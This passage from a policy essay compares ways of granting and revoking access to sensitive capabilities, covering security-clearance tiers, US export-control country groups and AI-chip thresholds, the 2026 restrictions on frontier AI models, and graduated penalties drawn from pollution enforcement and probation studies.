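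The US government has been speeding up its checks while reducing its investigation tiers from five to three under Trusted Workforce 2.0. The new tiers are low, moderate (which covers Secret) and high (which covers Top Secret). The clearance levels have not changed. If DCSA's estimate is roughly right, the government now finds some problems years earlier without dividing people into more tiers.

This is good evidence that a system with fixed tiers can become much more responsive. The government has not tried replacing clearances with scores, so this doesn't show that scores would do worse. But a score would depend on the same court and credit records, so it would also miss an unpaid spy who stayed out of trouble.

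A score could respond automatically while a case waits for an investigator, which would be useful with 27,000 cases in the queue. An agency could get much of that benefit from its existing tiers by moving someone with a serious alert from Top Secret to Secret work until an investigator is free.

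## What happens at the boundaries between groups and thresholds

A grantor that vets individuals can respond when one of them changes, but one that trusts whole countries has to treat everyone in a country alike and change their access together. The United States controls exports largely this second way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods, software and technology with possible military uses may leave the country, and its decisions depend heavily on the destination.

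### How country groups work

An exporter starts with the item. BIS gives each controlled item a number and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. A chart shows whether those reasons require a licence for the destination. If so, the exporter looks for a licence exception, a standing permission that replaces an individual licence. Country groups matter mainly at this stage, as the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR* explains. The exporter must also check whether the buyer or the intended use separately requires a licence.

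BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists the groups. Group A consists mostly of members of international export-control agreements. Group B is a long list of countries that qualify for certain exceptions, and group C is empty. Group D contains countries that raise particular concerns. Its subgroup D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Group E contains Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

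The country groups overlap, so their letters don't rank countries by trust. Israel, for example, is in A, B and D at once. A single ranking couldn't show that BIS is relaxed about a country in one field and wary of it in another.

Strategic Trade Authorization, one of the most useful exceptions, covers many sensitive items. Countries in subgroup A:5 qualify for it even when BIS controls an item for several reasons, while countries in A:6 qualify for a narrower range of items.

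### Trusted firms in less trusted countries

A careful factory in a distrusted country is at a disadvantage because of its location. BIS can vet such a firm and name it a validated end user, which lets it receive approved items without a licence for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres. A similar arrangement applies in the United Arab Emirates, where only listed firms can receive goods under Strategic Trade Authorization.

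These schemes draw a second, finer boundary inside the first, which reduces false refusals but doesn't remove the risk posed by the country itself. An honest firm may still have to hand over its chips if its government demands them, and no inspection of the firm's own controls would reveal that risk.

### How long it takes to move a country

Until 2020 BIS treated Hong Kong as separate from the rest of China, so exporters could use licence exceptions for Hong Kong that they could not use for Shenzhen, just across the border. In May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that Hong Kong no longer deserved to be treated as autonomous, according to Thompson Hine SmarTrade's *Commerce Removes Hong Kong as a Separate Destination Under the EAR* (2020).

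The law firm Holland & Knight (2020) described what followed. BIS announced on 30 June that it was suspending Hong Kong's exceptions. President Trump signed an executive order on 14 July, and BIS published a formal notice on 31 July. On 23 December, BIS stopped listing Hong Kong as a separate destination.

Hong Kong lost its main privileges about five weeks after the announcement, although the full change took seven months. The exceptions it lost included ones for low-value shipments and for computers, according to Mohawk Global's *EAR Revised to Reflect Hong Kong License Suspensions*. Five weeks is quick for a government, but it gave buyers who saw the change coming enough time to stock up. It also excludes the period before the US government reached its conclusion, when Hong Kong's autonomy was already shrinking.

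India moved in the other direction, much more slowly. A joint US-Indian statement recognised India as a "major defense partner" in June 2016. In January 2017 BIS adopted a policy of generally approving licences for items controlled only for national security or regional stability, according to Baker McKenzie's *US BIS Implements Additional Phase of India-U.S. Export Control Cooperation* (2017). BIS also let validated end users in India put their imports to military use. BIS's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018) moved India from A:6 to A:5 that August, 26 months after the joint statement. India became the 37th country in the subgroup, The Wire (2018) reported.

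A cautious grantor would want to demote faster than it promotes, though two cases don't establish a pattern. In both, the change applied to every firm in the place, regardless of its record.

### Chips that fit under a limit

BIS also draws lines between products. In October 2022 it began to require licences for sending the most powerful AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The A100, made by the leading AI chip designer, Nvidia, could perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992.

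By November 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a link speed of 400. It later did the same with its next generation of chips, and the resulting H800 had a score more than three times the limit.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the rule's condition on link speed, so a high score alone was enough to trigger the controls. It also counted performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips that each stayed under the limit. For chips of moderate density, the controls started at a score of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368.

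| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Controlled under 2022 limits | Controlled under 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | no | no |

The revision took effect in November 2023, so the gap lasted about a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H20 was a much weaker processor, but it had faster memory than Nvidia's unrestricted H100, which helps when running a finished model. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 too.

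Designing a product to meet a limit is not necessarily evasion. If link speed had been what made the chips dangerous, the A800 would have been a safer product and the rule would have worked. Slower links made large clusters somewhat less efficient, but the limits covered only some of the features that made a chip useful to AI developers. Nvidia could give up those features and keep much of the rest.

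### Why people gather below a step

Income tax offers broader evidence of this behaviour. *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (Kleven and Waseem, 2013) examines tax records from Pakistan, where crossing into a higher bracket raised the rate on a person's *entire* income.

Suppose the rate is 5% on incomes up to 300,000 rupees and 7.5% on anyone who earns more. A person who earns 300,000 keeps 285,000, while a person who earns 301,000 keeps only about 278,400. Income has to reach about 308,100 before the higher earner is as well off. In general, if the rate rises from *t* to *t* + *j* at an income of *K*, the range in which earning more leaves someone poorer has a width of

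*K* × *j* / (1 − *t* − *j*)

Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp clusters of taxpayers just below such steps and too few people just above them. Yet most people in the losing ranges stayed there, although they would have been better off earning less. Some presumably didn't know about the step, and others couldn't adjust their income. The self-employed, who have more control over what they earn and report, clustered far more than wage earners did.

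A chip designer chooses the number that the government measures, much as a self-employed taxpayer does. A small exporter that has never read the rules is more like a wage earner. Thresholds therefore tend to catch people who aren't paying attention, while those with the most to gain from crossing a threshold can plan around it.

Increasing the requirements gradually would weaken the incentive to stay just below a threshold. Most countries apply a higher tax rate only to income above a threshold, so earning an extra rupee never makes anyone poorer. Similarly, an exporter could face slightly more inspection with each additional hundred chips, instead of none for the first 999 and a full licence application for the thousandth.

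### The AI Diffusion Rule

The government once wrote a rule with some of this gradation. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the last week of the Biden administration and sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany and Britain, faced few restrictions. Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. The middle tier contained all other countries, more than 120 in total.

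In the middle tier, requirements grew with quantity. A company could import chips with the combined power of up to about 1,700 H100s without a licence, and these didn't count towards its country's cap, according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Purchases beyond that generally counted towards a national cap equal to about 50,000 H100s up to 2027. A company that wanted far more could apply to become a validated end user, which required stricter security and could eventually let it import the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s.

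JD Supra describes two kinds of validated end user. Companies headquartered in allied countries could get a universal authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, while companies from the middle tier could get only a national one.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the export controls aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Applying the controls worldwide made sense because a smuggler could otherwise set up a company in a country that didn't need a licence. Scaling them by the number of chips also made sense, because a university with 200 chips can't train a leading model and a company with 100,000 probably can.

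The boundaries still caused problems. Germany was in the top tier and Poland in the middle one, although both belong to the European Union, where goods cross borders freely. The allowance for small purchases encouraged buyers to split large orders, since 30 companies that each bought 1,700 H100s would have 51,000 in total. BIS excluded companies whose ultimate parent was in an embargoed country (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025), but a smuggler would try to hide the parent company.

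Industry and allied governments protested, and critics warned that middle-tier countries would turn to suppliers outside the United States. In May 2025, shortly before most requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department later called it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Because BIS never enforced the rule, nobody knows whether the caps would have held or how many buyers would have split their orders.

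### Chip rules in late 2026

The replacement took 18 months. In February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule under which it might require investment in US data centres, or security guarantees, before approving exports of 200,000 chips or more. It withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, according to *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (Freifeld, 2026).

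BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence to ship to three subgroups of group D and to five other countries where BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips will be passed on: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Singapore and Brazil are included despite their good general standing as members of group A. A smuggler in Malaysia might move to the Philippines, which is not on the list, though the Commerce Secretary can add countries.

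Companies with US headquarters don't need the licence in those five countries, provided the exporter reports the shipments. This resembles the validated end-user programme without the individual vetting. A Malaysian company with excellent security needs a licence that an American company next door doesn't. The government can punish the American company more easily if chips go missing, which is a reason to trust it more, but its building could be just as easy to break into. BIS removed the data-centre version of the validated end-user programme, among other provisions, according to an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

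In 2009 BIS concluded that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could then rent one in another country. The new rule also addresses this gap by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or an embargoed country.

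That amount is a combined processing score of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have been 2.7 times the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres would apparently stay below it. Training a single large model across such sites would be difficult, so the limit covers the most worrying use fairly well. But running finished models for customers doesn't require connected sites.

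| Measure | How quantity matters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Requirements rise in steps as a company buys more, with a cap for each country | Never enforced, repealed November 2026 |
| China licensing policy, January 2026 | Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to US users | Adopted |
| Draft rule, February 2026 | Extra conditions from 200,000 chips | Withdrawn |
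| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licence needed above a combined score of 12,000,000 | In force |

The second row comes from BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips. Both measures that BIS has kept use a single quantity cut-off. Only the Diffusion Rule raised its requirements in several steps.

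### Eighteen days in June

Export controls were extended to AI models themselves in June 2026, using a very crude boundary. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of the technology behind its restricted Mythos models.

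Amazon's security researchers then reportedly found a way around the model's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, and the government acted within about a day. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

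Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains. The company shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer of the two. This order makes some sense because officials can check a short list of organisations but not millions of people.

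The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, only government-approved customers could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 customers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The company said it did not want this process to become the long-term default and expected to widen access within weeks.

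The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began to return. But in July The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval of the partner lists for their own cyber programmes. A White House official said participation was voluntary and denied that the government approved releases.

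### The security case and the unpublished criteria

The government had reason to worry. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos could find software flaws that criminals might exploit, and a way around the safeguards could have given anyone that ability. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the justification referred to emerging technologies essential to national security. OpenAI acknowledged that Sol might carry unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools.

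The public evidence for this order was much weaker. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said almost nobody in the industry thought the action had a factual basis. Stamos works for an AI security company, but many other specialists also objected.

The order's legal basis was doubtful too. BIS had long held that a company does not export software when foreigners use it on an American server without receiving the code, which is how people use Fable 5. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded every power the government could cite.

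Other critics focused on who was given access. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that about 100 organisations had access through the government's process by August, but that the government had published no eligibility criteria. Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." A refused company could not tell whether it had failed a security test, filled in a form incorrectly or offended someone.

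Secrecy is partly defensible. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers assess and improve their own systems. Secrecy may also make it harder to design a product just below a limit, since Nvidia could not have aimed for 2,368 with the H20 without knowing that the limit was 2,400.

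De Mooy would publish the thresholds and keep the tests classified, as export rules have done with encryption and computer hardware. De Mooy accepts that developers could stay under a published figure for training computation, or add dangerous abilities after training with little extra computing, and so would use the figure only as a first screen. The argument for secrecy applies to tests of models and is a much weaker reason to hide the criteria for customers, who could use them to improve their security before applying.

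### Whether a crude boundary is easier to enforce

Defenders of country groups and blanket bans can reply that a rough rule officials can enforce is better than a precise one they can't. Customs officers can check the address on a crate, for example, but not whether the company that ordered it is honest.

The argument is sound for some boundaries, but a crude line isn't necessarily enforceable. The June order divided the world into only two groups, and Anthropic couldn't tell which group a user belonged to. The list of 20 customers for Sol was far more selective but much easier to apply, because OpenAI knew who they were. Enforcement depends on whether whoever applies the rule can identify the feature that separates the groups. If Anthropic had already checked its users' passports, it could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans.

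How good finer checks need to be depends on the possible harm. Suppose 100 firms in a country want a capability and five are unreliable. Each reliable firm would produce a benefit of 1, and each unreliable one would do harm of 20. Admitting all of them is worth 95 − 100 = −5, so the grantor would do better to refuse the whole country. Now suppose the grantor vets each firm and wrongly refuses a tenth of the reliable ones, which leaves a benefit of 85.5. If the vetting catches a share *q* of the unreliable firms, the net value is

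85.5 − 100(1 − *q*)

This is positive as long as *q* is above about 15%, so even poor vetting beats a blanket refusal. But if each unreliable firm would do harm of 200, the vetting has to catch more than about 91% of them. Few grantors could be confident of doing that against a foreign intelligence service, so a blanket refusal is better for harms of that size.

Restricting access by nationality is especially harmful inside AI companies. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Many of them are now citizens, so a ban on foreign nationals would exclude fewer, but it would still remove many reliable people without removing any disloyal Americans. Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's exploits, had worked for a close ally's intelligence service.

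Just Security proposes vetting that increases with the damage a person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models would face questions about travel, contacts and financial ties abroad, and the few who could copy model weights would face the closest scrutiny. Arms-export rules already allow something similar for some foreign employees. An employer can vet a few thousand staff this way over several months, but could not have vetted the public in one Friday afternoon.

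In an emergency, a blunt order may be the only one available, and its duration matters as much as its scope. Rasser proposes a 72-hour review of any urgent claim, followed by a temporary order suited to the problem, such as closer logging or narrower access. Officials would have 30 days to justify the order in writing, and it would lapse if they missed the deadline.

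## Whether violations should bring small penalties or loss of access

Rasser suggests closer logging and narrower access as temporary measures for a risky AI model, but they can also serve as penalties. A grantor that catches a recipient breaking the rules can expel it at once, or reduce its access and increase scrutiny in steps, with expulsion as the last.

The right response depends partly on how strongly the violation suggests that the firm is unreliable. Suppose a testing firm has a 2% chance of being unreliable, and unreliable firms are twice as likely as reliable ones to file a required report late. One late report raises the chance to 3.9%, still below the 4.8% limit in the earlier example for exploit-writing. A second, if independent of the first, raises it to 7.5%, so the firm should drop to the lower level of access, where the limit was 25%. The firm should lose that level too after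 a fifth independent late report. But if unreliable firms are 200 times as likely to hide a leak, hiding one raises the chance from 2% to 80%, and the firm should lose all access immediately.

This calculation treats the firm's conduct as fixed, but penalties also change how recipients behave. If every violation leads to expulsion, recipients have a reason to hide their mistakes. For example, a firm might discover that an employee shared a password when the grantor has a 20% chance of finding out on its own. Reporting it would raise the firm's chance of expulsion from 20% to 100%. If a report led only to a few months of closer monitoring, which the firm considers a tenth as bad as expulsion, the firm would do better to report it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for many firms that report their own violations.

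### Sending violators to a closely watched group

Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) offers an explanation for why so many firms obey pollution rules when inspections are rare and fines are low. In his model, the regulator inspects one group of firms rarely and another group often. A firm in the first group that is caught breaking the rules moves to the second, and a firm in the second that passes an inspection has a chance of moving back.

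Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with these numbers:

| | Lightly watched group | Closely watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Effect of an inspection | Violators move to the other group | Firms that pass have a 90% chance of moving back |

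If obeying the rules costs 200 a period, a firm in the closely watched group that thinks only about the present will break them, because the expected fine is 150. But obeying also gives the firm a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9) of returning to the other group. If a cost next period counts for 90% of the same cost now, returning saves the firm about 277 in future costs. The chance of returning is worth about 112 (0.45 × 0.9 × 277), more than the extra 50 that obeying costs, so a firm that considers future costs will obey, an effect economists call leverage.

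About 31% of such firms would be in the closely watched group at any time, and all of those would obey the rules. The regulator would inspect 29% of firms each period. If it spread the same number of inspections evenly and fined every violator 300, the expected fine would be only 88, and none of the firms would obey.

The drawback is that the other 69% cheat until an inspector catches them. Firms with very low compliance costs always obey, firms with very high costs never do, and those in between obey only while the regulator is watching closely. This may be acceptable for minor paperwork violations, but a grantor could hardly accept it for the theft of exploits.

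Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the part of firms. When obeying the rules cost 200, students in the closely watched group broke them 37% of the time if passing an inspection gave them a 90% chance of leaving that group, and 49% of the time if it gave them a 10% chance. The model predicts 0% and 100%. A better chance of returning to good standing reduced violations, but by much less than the model predicts.

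Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the model's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that a regulator could manage with fewer inspections if it moved firms into the watched group at random and let them out only after they passed an inspection. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for the original puzzle, which is that the regulator tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

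Another variation adds a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that this can greatly reduce violations. They also note that if inspectors sometimes fail honest firms by mistake, every firm eventually ends up in the third group. Permanent expulsion has the same problem. If mistakes removed 1% of the remaining honest recipients each year, 18% would be gone after 20 years.

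### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a broader case for graduated responses in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, officials try to persuade a firm to fix the problem. The next levels are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties and suspension of the firm's licence, and the tip is permanent loss of the licence. Officials normally start at the base, move up if the firm does not cooperate, and come back down when it does.

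Intermediate penalties help make threats believable. A regulator whose only penalty is closing a hospital will rarely use it, because patients would suffer, and the hospital's managers know that. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that starting with punishment can make a well-meaning firm resentful. But they want the harshest penalty to remain available, because firms are more open to persuasion when they know it could follow.

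An AI company could build a pyramid of penalties that rises from a warning to closer logging, loss of exploit-writing, suspension and finally permanent expulsion. Anthropic can already take most of these steps because it has the right to narrow or withdraw a grant at any time, but recipients don't know which violations lead to which penalties.

The pyramid draws on earlier work by John Scholz. His *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* recommends a strategy "at once vengeful and forgiving", which punishes evasion and rewards cooperation with leniency. It works only if firms care enough about future dealings with the regulator to give up the quick gains from evasion, so it does not deter someone who plans to steal once and leave.

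### Air pollution and repeat violators

The best evidence that penalties should depend on a recipient's record comes from American factories. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies how the EPA and state agencies enforce the Clean Air Act. Its data cover 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. About 88% of the plants had no recorded violations in that time.

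A plant that breaks the rules becomes a regular violator and faces more inspections. It becomes a high-priority violator if it meets any of 15 criteria. Some criteria cover a single serious offence, such as operating without a required permit, and one covers any "chronic or recalcitrant violator". A high-priority violator faces still more inspections, larger fines and strict deadlines, and keeps that status until it has resolved all its outstanding violations, including minor ones. About 4% of the plants had this status at some point.

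An oil refinery in Texas entered this status in 2011, when a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. The next year, it had a minor release and was fined twice as much as it had been for similar releases before. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

Blundell and colleagues simulated what would happen if fines did not depend on a plant's status, because no agency had tried this. They used the records to estimate how likely a plant in each situation was to face an inspection, a fine or a change of status. In their model, the owner of each violating plant decides every quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment by comparing its cost with the fines and scrutiny it would probably avoid.

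The records do not show the owners' costs, so Blundell and colleagues set up a large grid of possible costs and calculated which mix of owners would best reproduce what the plants did, including how often the same plants invested again. For the most common type of owner, with 44% of plants, an investment was as unwelcome as a $450,000 fine and an inspection as unwelcome as a $37,400 fine. They then used these estimates to simulate other ways of setting fines. The figures below are averages per plant per quarter.

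| Simulated policy | Fines | Plants with high-priority status | Pollution damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines rise with status, as they did | $320 | 1.4% | $1.53 million |
| Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | $320 | 30.8% | $4.04 million |
| Same fine for all violators, pollution unchanged | $1,980 | 2.8% | $1.53 million |
| Double fines for high-priority violators | $360 | 1.0% | $1.48 million |
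| Fines equal to the extra damage | $55,240 | 1.7% | $1.32 million |

If all violators in the same industry, region and risk group paid the same fine, pollution damage would rise by 164%. Preventing that rise would require about six times as much in fines. The damage estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95% range of $1.7 million to $6.4 million, but even the low end is higher than the damage under the existing policy.

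The last two rows show the limits of escalation. Doubling the fines for the worst group would reduce pollution damage by only about 3%. Charging violators for the full extra damage would reduce it by 14%, mainly because fewer plants would violate regularly, but fines would be 173 times as high. The existing policy is deliberately lenient with first violations so that repeating them looks expensive. A regulator can accept this leniency with air pollution because a few months of extra smoke from one plant usually does limited harm.

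The simulation holds the inspection rules fixed, so it does not test whether inspecting repeat violators more often helps. The records also omit small improvements that plants make to their processes. If owners would make fewer of these under flat fines, the study underestimates the benefit of escalation.

This graduated response depends mostly on which of three categories a plant is in: compliant, violator or high-priority violator. Within the two violator categories, a longer list of recent violations also led to more inspections and fines. Still, the EPA got much of the benefit of responding to a plant's record without scoring each plant.

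Graduated penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations, and officials have to impose them. *Profiting from Pollution* estimates that firms profit from 36% of Clean Air Act violations even after paying the fine, and from almost every large one. Penalties would have to be about four times as high to remove the profit. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a campaign group, found that only 12% of facilities with air violations faced any enforcement action in the past year. A firm that expects its early violations to go unpunished has little reason to fear a larger penalty for later ones.

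### Shrinking an operator after an accident

Fines don't work well against an operator that could cause more damage than it can pay for. *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti, Rochet and Villeneuve, 2010) works out the best contract for such an operator. The operator can make rare, costly accidents less likely by taking care, but nobody else can see whether it does. Under that contract, an operator with a poor record has to shrink after an accident, and one that goes long enough without an accident can grow.

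If neglecting safety saves an operator *B* a year per unit of scale and raises the yearly chance of an accident by *q*, the operator gains nothing by neglecting safety as long as each accident costs it at least *B*/*q* per unit of scale in future earnings.

For example, a company might run ten chemical tanks. Neglect saves $10,000 a year per tank and raises the chance of an accident by five percentage points, so an accident has to cost the company $200,000 per tank, or $2 million in total, to deter neglect. If the company expects to earn $3 million from the contract, one accident reduces its expected earnings to $1 million. It could not lose another $2 million, so it would have little reason to be careful with ten tanks. Under the contract, it can therefore run only five tanks, for which a loss of $1 million is enough. Another accident soon afterwards would shut the company down. If it avoids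 accidents, its expected earnings recover, and eventually it can run more tanks.

Closing five useful tanks is wasteful, but the operator would be careless without the threat of closure. Similarly, a grantor could cut a testing firm's authorised users from 75 to 40 after a leak. This is a good argument for changing access in small steps, because the right scale of access depends on exactly how much the recipient still has to lose.

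The model assumes that everyone sees each accident when it happens, although only the operator knows how careful it has been. But thefts of exploits can stay hidden for years, as Peter Williams's did. If the grantor notices only half of all accidents, each one it notices has to cost the operator twice as much. The tank company's $3 million would then support seven tanks at the start instead of ten.

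The model also assumes that the operator wants to keep its future earnings, which is not true of a spy. It further assumes that the work is worth doing despite the accidents that happen even with proper care, and this may not hold for a laboratory that could start a pandemic.

### Quick, modest penalties for people on probation

Penalties that work on companies may not work on individuals. Probation allows offenders to stay out of prison if they meet conditions such as avoiding drugs. Officers often let violations build up until a judge sends the offender to prison for years. In 2004 Judge Steven Alm started HOPE, a programme in Hawaii that punished every violation quickly but mildly. After a formal warning, probationers took random drug tests. Officers arrested anyone who failed, and a judge usually ordered a few days in jail, with longer stays for further violations.

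Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, randomly assigned 330 probationers to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation and followed them for a year. The HOPE group missed 9% of their appointments, compared with 23% for the ordinary probation group, and did much better on other measures. Judges also learned that longer jail stays did not reduce later violations, which supported the idea that certainty matters more than severity.

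The US government then paid for a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, with 743 people in HOPE and 761 on ordinary probation. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) concluded that HOPE was unlikely to produce better results or lower costs for most offenders like these.

| Outcome | Hawaii: HOPE | Hawaii: ordinary probation | Four-site trial |
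|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 21% | 47% | No clear difference |
| Failed drug tests | 13% | 46% | Less likely under HOPE, among the 149 people tested for the study |
| Lost probation | 7% | 15% | 26% under HOPE, 22% under ordinary probation |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, according to CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's database of programme ratings. It rates HOPE as ineffective based on this trial. The project's final report, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), found that HOPE worked about as well as ordinary probation but cost more.

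Some results were better. Martin reports in *A hopeful approach* that 15% of HOPE participants in the four sites were arrested for property crimes, compared with 20% of the others. In Hawaii, some benefit lasted for more than six years, though it was smaller than in the first year. But when Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024) combined 24 evaluations of HOPE and similar programmes in *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, they found only a very small reduction in reoffending.

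Poor execution does not fully explain the failure, because each of the four sites met a basic standard on at least nine of the programme's 11 main elements. Martin suggests that the final threat, prison, may have been weaker where the law limited prison terms for breaking probation. In Hawaii, Alm warned people that they could face 5, 10 or 20 years. If Martin is right, the small penalties depended on the large one behind them, much as Ayres and Braithwaite argued.

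These trials weaken the claim that quick, certain penalties reliably change behaviour, but they are less informative about companies. Hawken and Kleiman's argument was about reckless and impulsive people, who pay little attention to distant threats. A testing firm that hopes to use a model for years is more like a refinery than a person addicted to methamphetamine, though an individual with a grudge or a gambling debt may be more like the probationers.

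In the four-site trial, HOPE participants had more recorded violations than the others, perhaps partly because officers tested them more often. A grantor that checks a recipient more often after a first mistake will likewise find more mistakes, even if the recipient's conduct has not changed. If each one triggers the next penalty, the extra checks alone could lead to expulsion. The grantor should therefore count violations per check rather than total violations.

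### When the first violation is the catastrophe

Graduated penalties help only if a recipient's early violations are visible and the grantor can survive them. If 20 of 1,000 recipients are unreliable, 15 might begin with a small violation that does 1 unit of harm, and 5 with a catastrophe that does 1,000. Those 5 would do 5,000 units of harm before the grantor had any violation to respond to, whatever penalties it had planned. Only better vetting or a lower starting level of access would reduce that harm.

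The choice of penalty matters for the other fifteen. Suppose the grantor uses a three-step ladder that ends in expulsion, and each of them commits two more violations than under immediate expulsion. If those violations are also small, with a harm of 1 each, the ladder adds only 30 in harm. Immediate expulsion would cause a far larger loss, 1,000 in total, if 100 reliable recipients also made a small mistake and each lost a year of access worth 10.

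But if each further violation had a one-in-ten chance of being a catastrophe, about three of the fifteen would cause one before reaching the last step, and the ladder would add harm of nearly 2,900. On these numbers, expulsion becomes the better policy once that chance passes about 3%. A grantor might therefore use the ladder for late reports and careless password handling, but not for unexplained copying of exploit code.

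Neither approach deters a recipient who can steal something worth more to them than their access. If a recipient's future access is worth $3 million and the grantor would detect a theft half the time, the threat of expulsion deters only thefts worth less than $1.5 million. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent, but Williams stole for three years despite it.

When the meaning of a violation is unclear, the grantor can suspend access while it investigates. Suspending the 100 reliable recipients for two weeks would mean a loss of about 38, compared with 1,000 from expelling them for a year, and the fifteen unreliable ones could do nothing new in the meantime. The investigators would still have to tell the two groups apart within the two weeks.

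## Whether access can be taken back

A grantor can suspend a recipient only while it still controls the capability. A grantor using graduated access relies on that control more than one using fixed tiers, because it admits people on thin evidence and expects to correct mistakes later. Graduated access therefore suits capabilities that the grantor can give out in parts and take back.

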